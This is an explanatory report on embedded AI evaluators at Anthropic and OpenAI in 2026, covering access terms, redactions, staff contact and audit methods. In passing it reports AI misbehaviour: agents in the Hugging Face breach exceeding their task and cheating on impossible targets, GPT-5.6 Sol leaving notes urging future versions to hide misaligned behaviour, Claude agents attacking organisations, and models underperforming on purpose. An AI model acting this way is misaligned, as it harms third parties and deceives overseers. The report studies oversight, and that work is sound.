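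The findings of 5 November were more damaging. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold of "dramatic acceleration". This does not prove that Anthropic's August claim was false at the time, because METR's estimate is for October and its range of 1.3 to 3 times extends well below the threshold. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

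The Hugging Face report contains evidence both for and against OpenAI. The investigators found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and found none that had tried to alert a person. In OpenAI's favour, the main model was a research model not meant for release, and there were few signs that agents had tried to deceive people. On OpenAI's own question about the test, the investigators noted that an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

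METR published unwelcome conclusions even when the developer controlled the redactions. It is less clear whether deeper access produced more such conclusions, because METR had its deepest access in the most recent reviews, when the models were also more capable and it was asking different questions.

### Why these cases cannot show how often developers withhold evidence

METR carried out all seven reviews, and five of them concern Anthropic alone. Google and Meta appear only in the *Frontier Risk Report*, in which METR avoided prominent comparisons between companies. In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate four incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. That investigation will help, but it won't add a new reviewer or company.

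Even seven randomly chosen reviews would be too few to show that withholding is rare. If developers withheld important evidence in 35% of all reviews, there would still be a 5% chance that a random seven included no such case. If reviewers noticed only half of the cases, there would be the same 5% chance of their noticing none in seven reviews at a true rate of 70%. The two gaps METR found were in answers and data it had decided to pursue, and no one knows how many it would have found elsewhere.

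The seven reviews were not a random sample, because each required a company's consent. A developer with a great deal to hide can decline a review or, under the terms of the *Frontier Risk Report*, drop out unnoticed. If every company with damaging evidence did so, the published reviews would contain none, however common it was. Damaging evidence could instead be overrepresented if companies invite METR mainly after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI did.

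## What do the embedded evaluator agreements of late 2026 allow outsiders to see?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which its models improve, and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

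An employee can open a file because its name looks odd, or ask a colleague why a test never finished, but an outsider can do so only if the contract allows it. Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives METR access to roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see, with a few exceptions. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These give the evaluators access to particular items for each assessment, and the evaluators have to ask for anything else.

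The difference matters most for evidence the auditor doesn't know about. If an engineer at Anthropic abandoned a test in August, METR's team might come across it in a shared folder or hear about it from her. An evaluator at OpenAI would have to request the test, and would have no reason to think it existed.

### The talks over publication

In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Another said the main obstacle was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models relied on training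 and computing data that Anthropic would not want its competitors to see.

OpenAI had already published in September what it wanted from outside assessors, listing four areas to test and seven principles to follow, including time for the company to fix findings before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay makes sense if the finding is a security hole that an attacker could use. It also allows a developer to correct a fault without readers learning that it existed, unless the auditor also describes the original fault, as METR did when it published two versions of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

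### The terms compared

The table leaves out Goodfire, whose published terms are too vague to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models and checkpoints, monitoring systems | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw chains of thought |
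| Records | Roughly what the risk teams can see | Relevant code and training data, test results, transcripts and rewards from training, flagged behaviours | Samples of training and test transcripts, monitoring records for that run | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
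| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; anything OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | Other training runs, in the first phase | Whatever OpenAI declines to share on request |
| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute them publicly | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Not reported | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
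| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; remarks by staff need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof | METR may publish findings | Transluce has editorial control, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Duration | Not reported | Six people for four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December |
| Funding | METR takes no payment for assessments | Not reported | METR takes no payment for assessments | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

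### Anthropic and METR

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic tells its staff to treat them like colleagues who work on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture with them.

Each exception could hide evidence for or against the company. Customer data might show that an agent deleted a client's files, or that the client had told it to. In the earlier billing system example, lawyers did not want to release the investigation document that cleared the agent. If Anthropic had such a document and it was privileged, METR could not see it either.

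Architecture, the design of a model (such as how its layers connect) as distinct from its trained weights, is the hardest exception to judge. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Attackers can also target even careful evaluators. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

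But the architecture can also determine whether anyone can monitor the model. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn had warned colleagues about possible new designs that would speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. An auditor who could not see the design might conclude that monitoring worked well without knowing that it would fail on the next model. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture after an internal review when the stakes justify it. This helps, but Anthropic decides whether the stakes are high enough.

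METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's consent. It may also describe Anthropic's redactions and say whether they were justified, provided it does not reveal what they covered. An objection from METR would embarrass Anthropic, so the company has a reason not to redact too much. The heavy redactions in METR's November report suggest that the categories of information Anthropic can redact may still be broad, but METR began that work in August and may have done some of it under different terms.

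The agreement also prevents the rest of METR from seeing what the six team members see, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means the team can't show a puzzling log to other METR colleagues, even those most likely to understand it.

### Anthropic's other evaluators

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval and can publicly challenge redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and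 wider publication rights afterwards.

Because publication needs Anthropic's approval, a favourable review proves little if Anthropic would have blocked a critical one, just as ten clean tests prove little if the developer chose them. If Anthropic would have approved a critical review as readily, the approval requirement does not change the weight of the evidence. Nothing indicates that Anthropic has blocked a review by SecureBio, but readers cannot know how it would respond to a damaging one. A developer does have unusually good reasons to check a text about biological weapons before publication.

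Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on evaluations, adversarial testing and checks that models behave as intended. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires evaluators of frontier models to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet this requirement, because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies run a joint business group. A consultancy of Accenture's size probably depends little on any one client, but the people who run the joint group have an interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic has given METR more access and broader publication rights than its other evaluators, so an assessment by Faculty is not equivalent to one by METR.

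### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different task. Apollo is to examine subversion, meaning models' attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep them or their later versions under human control. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

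OpenAI agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is valuable but hard to enforce, because OpenAI may still refuse on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and only OpenAI knows its real reason. Apollo therefore thinks an independent evaluation needs the same access as an employee, including to logs and documents that a developer might prefer to hide, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, gave the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. Only someone with the training data can tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

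METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, including a search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, and can draw samples that OpenAI did not pick. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. A second METR assessment is to test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides were still discussing its scope in November, Infobae reported in *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

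Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of any of the agreements. Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training and judge how well they detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can request more material during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish its requests, OpenAI's decisions on them, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

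This public list of requests partly makes up for Transluce's limited access. If the list shows that OpenAI refused to share the results of a particular test, readers can ask why, which they couldn't do if they knew only that Transluce had "limited access". But the list won't include evidence that Transluce never knew to request.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was internal-only. If Transluce had tested that model beforehand and found that it deceived people or ignored limits, Transluce could not have told the public. The ban also covers reassuring results. Transluce could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. An unfavourable result would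 reach people with authority over OpenAI, but outsiders could not check how they responded.

Goodfire's role is closer to technical help than to an audit. Its researchers will analyse the internal workings of models to monitor training, find faults and improve alignment, and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire also intends to publish some of its findings. This work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a developer's consultant has no duty to tell the public which of the developer's claims failed.

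### What Apollo may learn from staff

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised OpenAI employees. OpenAI selects them, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't yet authorised.

This kind of selection can remove incriminating evidence even if OpenAI chooses in good faith. A manager who wants to be helpful will probably name the people who designed the monitoring system, since they know the most about it. An engineer who switched it off for a weekend because it slowed down her work is less likely to be named. If she goes to Apollo herself, OpenAI will find out, so she may decide not to risk it.

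The rule can also exclude exculpatory evidence. Apollo might find a transcript in which a model appears to copy its own weights to another server. The contractor who set up that server as a decoy for a test could quickly explain this, but Apollo may not know his name, and he may not be on the list. This error is easier to correct because OpenAI has a strong motive to find him once it knows what Apollo suspects.

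A list also helps staff, because employees on it know that they may talk and don't have to guess which remarks could get them fired. OpenAI can also brief them about what is secret. These are good reasons to authorise staff, but they don't explain why OpenAI should choose which staff to authorise. Apollo could pick names from an organisation chart, and OpenAI could object to individuals, giving reasons.

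Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that conversations with staff help outsiders discover what they have overlooked. Without Slack, an assessor must rely on what people choose to say in formal interviews, and Apollo has to keep a record of these.

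The second filter, attestation, applies after the conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to Apollo's statement in thezvi.

An invented example shows how attestation could tilt a report. Apollo hears ten remarks that support OpenAI's claims and ten that undermine them, all true. OpenAI attests to nine of the favourable remarks and four of the unfavourable ones. Apollo can prove three more unfavourable remarks from its records, but not the last favourable one, so its report contains nine favourable remarks and seven unfavourable ones. Without those records, the report would contain nine and four. Readers could learn that OpenAI had declined to attest to some remarks, but not what those remarks were.

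Attestation can also improve the evidence. Employees misremember things, and some hold grudges. The rule stops Apollo from publishing an engineer's mistaken story that a model sabotaged a project, which would be false incriminating evidence. An attested remark is also stronger evidence than a casual one, because the company has staked its reputation on it by formally confirming it.

But OpenAI may refuse to attest to a remark that would help it, because a formal statement about an incident could be used against the company in court. California is already suing it over its agents' behaviour. Its lawyers might prefer not to explain why a strange log was harmless. Apollo would then have to publish the log without the explanation, or leave out both.

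### The dismissals at OpenAI

The rules on contact with staff were particularly delicate because OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, over their handling of sensitive information. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers saw on the phones that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with the researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three at simultaneous meetings.

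Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Wang warned that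 other employees would now fear for their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. The note, published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach.

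The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people use them for privacy, and researchers who feared retaliation might too. An employer may have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But if the researchers' account is correct, OpenAI did not tell even them in writing what they had supposedly done, which is harder to explain.

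Whichever side is right, the dismissals could lead employees to tell auditors less. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that embedded evaluators can work only if safety researchers have clear lines of trust with both executives and the evaluators. Mowshowitz argues that, to undo the damage, OpenAI has to convince its staff that safety advocacy played no part in the dismissals. In the earlier example of five employees who know about a deleted log, silence was about 1.7 times as likely if there was nothing to report as if there was. If fear of dismissal halved each employee's chance of reporting the deletion from 10% to 5%, that ratio would fall to 1.3, and the absence of complaints would provide almost no evidence in the developer's favor.

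The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's list of authorised staff does this for one project, but by restricting contact, whereas the researchers had wanted open dialogue with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who take part, and it may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are normal for people who will see trade secrets, but a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic. OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods.

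Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if the company it investigates has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but its description of the terms largely matches what the assessors have published. Different terms aren't suspicious in themselves, since a review of test quality needs different records from a search for subversion. But they make it harder for readers to tell whether OpenAI limited an assessor's access because of the task or because of what the assessor might find.

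Money is less of a problem for the non-profits. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk losing a developer's goodwill, which a small consultancy could not. Goodfire's incentives are more mixed. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it might one day receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

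An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to do another assessment. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not agreed on the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it next time. A contract that set the terms of the second assessment before the first report came out would remove that pressure on Transluce.

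### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Alexander Meinke, head of research at Apollo, complained publicly about Apollo's access. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as one part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Outside experts told TechCrunch that, on that basis, Apollo could not credibly judge whether OpenAI's systems act as their makers intend.

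Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing talks. By his account, the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and Apollo could ask for more. N1's *AI istraživači tvrde da im OpenAI ograničava provjeru sigurnosti njegovih modela* attributes the remark about asking for more to Meinke. If that is correct, the two sides agree on that point.

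Both descriptions may be accurate, because the largest run in OpenAI's history could contain far more transcripts than six people can read in four months and still be one part of one model's training. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee known as roon called the disputed part the complete training run of a frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with Infobae's description of the same part as the reinforcement learning stage, unless roon meant the whole of that stage.

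The material's value depends on how well it fits Apollo's four claims. Records of a large reinforcement learning run are good evidence on whether that run rewarded subversion. They are much weaker evidence on whether models attempted subversion during internal use, because that claim covers every model that OpenAI's staff used and everything those models did. Apollo would need logs of internal use to test it, and an attempt could have involved a model that Apollo was never allowed to examine.

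OpenAI could reasonably begin with one run, provided it widened access before the second report, because Apollo plans to report on training incentives separately from tests, internal use and detectability. But Meinke was describing the full scope, and OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo selected public and unreleased models, in the plural. The announcement also limited access to what the parties agreed, so OpenAI may have kept to its contract while giving Apollo too little access to test all four claims.

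In a memo siding with Apollo, Nightingale called the access "insufficient" for Apollo's task and less than OpenAI had announced. It predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be better than a favourable conclusion based on one run, provided readers did not mistake "no conclusion" for "no problem found".

OpenAI's broader defence is that embedded evaluations are new. It told NPR that no standards for them exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. It is largely right about the standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter and METR's October proposal are non-binding requests, and AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its conditions, covers outside evaluations in general. A pilot can also reveal security problems before a company opens more of its systems. But Altman had already promised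 employee-like access in September, and Anthropic had announced something close to it a month before OpenAI's pilot. thezvi welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment, and Transluce's description of its access supports that conclusion.

By 5 December neither side had publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders could not tell exactly where the limit was. The talks had not finished, and Apollo's final report had no announced date. Apollo could settle part of the argument by publishing a list of its requests and OpenAI's answers, as Transluce has promised to do.

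## When may a developer withhold evidence, and what can be done instead?

OpenAI may refuse Apollo Research's requests on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and every developer has material that it would be reckless to share freely. But most of the harm developers fear would come from someone copying or publishing the material, and a developer can often prevent that by controlling how an auditor reads it instead of withholding it. Legal privilege is the main exception, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can itself waive the privilege.

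### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes the fullest case for limiting access. The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers, and its report describes its members' practices. The report recommends that assessors receive only the information they need, and that they prove they can protect sensitive material before receiving any.

Limiting access to what an auditor needs is ordinary security practice. Each extra person with access has a laptop someone could steal and a password someone could trick them into revealing. If the auditor can answer its question without the training data, handing over the data adds risk but no evidence. The Forum also says that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. Supervised access takes staff time too, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer may have nobody with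 the right experience to spare.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It concludes that, because of these limits, evaluators should have deep access and should publish their evidence and reasoning.

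A rule of minimum access is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide what the minimum is. An auditor can say exactly what it needs to repeat a particular test, but not what it needs to find out whether a test is missing. The Forum itself wants reviewers to notice when a developer relies on supportive data and dismisses contrary findings. A reviewer who has only the documents the developer thought necessary is unlikely to notice this.

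### Trade secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A competitor that learned eight months' worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with roughly half the computing power, even without stealing any files. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

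Training methods are also evidence. METR needed to know how Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4 before it could judge whether the model might have learned to hide its reasoning. A developer that refuses to answer such a question may be hiding a mistake, but it also loses the chance to show that it made none.

A non-disclosure agreement helps protect trade secrets, because information can legally remain a trade secret if its owner shares it only under a duty of confidence. The developer can also leave out details that the audit doesn't need. For example, an auditor asking what behaviour the training rewarded doesn't need to know the engineering techniques that made the training cheaper. To check that the tested model is the one on sale, the auditor may need only an identification number for each version. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that this number could be arbitrary and reveal nothing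 about the design.

How a contract defines confidential information matters as much as the duty to protect it. OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with assessors in November 2025. Under one, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. Another treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work the assessor produces by using those models. An assessor's own incriminating finding about an unreleased model can therefore become OpenAI's confidential information.

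Some reasons for secrecy deserve no protection in an audit. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer might keep its training data private to avoid liability for copyright infringement or mishandled data. It might also obscure which version of a model it submitted for testing, so that a cautious version passes the audit and a more useful one goes on sale. An outsider can't easily distinguish these motives from fear of competitors. An auditor should therefore ask for a specific reason for each refusal and offer a restriction on access that would address that reason.

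### Theft of model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get the copy back. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. Google supported the project.

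The taskforce rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. The table shows some of its ratings.

| What the auditor can do | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
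| Change the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| See evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

Even queries carry a medium risk of theft, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. It is also among the most useful, since fine-tuning restored the full performance of models that had underperformed on purpose. A developer can reduce this conflict between security and usefulness by letting the auditor fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's own servers and then deleting the copy, so that no change reaches the product.

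Fear of theft is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's machines, but a weaker reason to refuse white-box tests, because the developer can run the auditor's calculations itself and return the results. Those results may still leak some information, since log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. The taskforce recommends systems that block exports, physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically. Automatic expiry matters because, as Hurel and colleagues found, stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse.

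These ratings are expert judgements, which the taskforce calls indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of the taskforce's examples don't involve auditors. Its list of access types also omits incident tickets, staff messages and interviews. These can contain secrets of their own, but reading that an agent got into the billing system would not enable anyone to steal a model.

### Dangerous technical information

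A description of how a safeguard works can help someone defeat it, and the answers to a biology test may themselves be hazardous. But if the developer withholds this evidence, the auditor can't check the safeguard for weaknesses, and the developer can't show that its model passed the test.

Publishing sensitive evidence is usually more dangerous than showing it to an auditor. An auditor with relevant expertise and security clearance could read the material on site and publish only its conclusion. If the auditor finds a flaw, it can tell the developer immediately and tell the public after the developer fixes it. The taskforce recommends contracts that require auditors to report any dangerous capability they discover to the developer within a fixed number of hours.

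A developer that withholds evidence can disclose what it withheld and why. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups studied people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic altered or removed categories of conversation that showed how users had got round its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of the categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones it had changed and why. The researchers could therefore judge how much the changes affected their results, but they could not check Anthropic's judgement about what was dangerous.

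### Customers' and employees' data

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, and companies give AI agents their source code. Showing auditors this information could hurt customers, break the developer's promises to them and, in Europe, violate data protection law. But excluding customers' records, as METR's agreement with Anthropic does, can also exclude evidence for or against the developer.

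An auditor rarely needs to know who the customer was. The developer can replace names with codes and supply only the sessions relevant to a claim, provided the auditor picks the sessions. It should use the same code for the same person throughout. If one employee dismissed 300 safety alerts in an afternoon, the auditor needs to see that one person dismissed all 300, but doesn't need that person's name.

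Replacing names with codes works less well for staff messages, because colleagues' jokes and job titles can still identify a person. Employees may also have written about their health or a dispute with a manager. Someone outside the audited team could remove such passages and mark each removal. The auditor could then ask to see a few of them in private to check that they were personal.

### Legal privilege

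In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients made to get or give legal advice. A related rule protects "work product", the documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. These rules let people speak frankly to lawyers. An engineer who thought her account of an incident would be read out in court might leave out her own mistakes, making it harder for the company to learn what went wrong.

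Attorney-client privilege protects conversations with a lawyer, not the facts discussed in them, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An auditor can't expect to read what an engineer told the company's lawyer. But privilege doesn't justify stopping the auditor from asking the engineer whether she switched off a monitor, or from reading the monitor's logs.

A company that voluntarily shows a privileged communication to an outsider generally gives up (or "waives") the privilege. Unlike a trade secret, the communication usually loses its protection even if the outsider signed a non-disclosure agreement. The company's opponents in a lawsuit can then demand it, and sometimes other documents on the same subject. OpenAI would take this risk in its case against California if it gave Apollo its lawyers' account of an incident.

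The rule for work product is more lenient. A company usually loses that protection only if it shows the document to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to obtain. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had lost both kinds of protection by giving documents to the government's defence-contract auditors. In 2010 another appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost work-product protection by showing material to its financial auditor, Deloitte, which had a professional duty to keep it confidential. A developer's lawyers can't be sure that a court would treat an AI auditor like Deloitte, particularly if the auditor may publish without the developer's consent. US law lets banks show privileged documents to their supervisors and keep the privilege against everyone else, but that rule doesn't cover developers who show documents to private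 auditors.

An internal investigation is hard to audit if lawyers run it. The lawyers choose whom to interview and may hire the technical experts, so the interview notes, the experts' analysis and the conclusions may all be privileged. The auditor would then have only the raw logs and whatever staff still remember. It would have to repeat much of the investigation, and might not know whom the lawyers spoke to or which questions they avoided.

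The developer can also waive the privilege selectively, releasing an investigation that clears an agent while withholding another that found a violation. Courts limit this kind of selection in lawsuits, but in a voluntary audit only the contract can. It could require a developer that relies on one privileged report to either release the others about the same incident or drop the claim that depends on that report.

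A less drastic solution is to split the investigation. Engineers write a factual report so that the company can fix the problem, and the auditor may read it. Lawyers write separate advice about liability, which stays private. But the developer's opponents in court could probably obtain the factual report too. Capital One had to hand over its consultant's report because the court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Companies that fear this outcome may ask investigators to write down as little as possible, which would leave the auditor worse off. At a minimum, the auditor could ask for a list of investigations with their dates and subjects, to see where evidence was missing.

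### Secure rooms, company laptops and separate teams

An auditor in a secure room can read documents but not copy them. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such rooms, escorts and temporary accounts. A secure room is suitable for reading a 50-page description of a safeguard, but to examine the 1.2 million message-board entries from the Hugging Face breach, the auditor would also need to run search software and AI graders inside the room.

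A laptop owned by the developer is more practical for large records. The developer can block copying and cut off access if someone steals the laptop. But it can also record which files the auditor opened and whom the auditor contacted, so the developer can easily identify an engineer who approaches the auditor through the company's chat system. The auditor therefore needs its own device for drafts and confidential interviews.

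An auditor can also restrict access within its own organisation. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), its researchers can view transcripts only from models they are authorised for, and its computers run only approved software. METR also monitors logs for signs of unauthorised access. An auditor with similar controls could let two specialists read about a model's architecture and tell their colleagues only whether the developer's monitoring would still work on it. The colleagues would have to trust the specialists, so it would help if the two came from different organisations and reached their conclusions separately.

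### Queries run on the auditor's behalf

Anthropic's research pilot shows how an outsider can study records without reading them. Groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and a tool sorted the answers into categories. The researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic could review their publications for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that would help people misuse Claude, but could not block findings just because they were inconvenient.

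The method protected users, and Imperial College London audited its privacy. But a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read them. The researchers first tested their questions on a public dataset. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real conversations with Claude, because people in the public dataset used AI more casually. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

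An auditor may also be looking for a single violation, which would be 0.0004% of 250,000 conversations and would not be visible in a larger category. Counting the conversations that software flags as suspicious doesn't solve this. Suppose 50 of the 250,000 contain a violation, and the software catches 80% of violations but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. It would flag about 2,540 conversations, compared with about 2,500 if there were no violations, and chance alone could account for the difference. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to find out whether any contain a violation. At a minute each, that would take one person about a week, and an auditor could do it in a secure room after the developer had removed the names.

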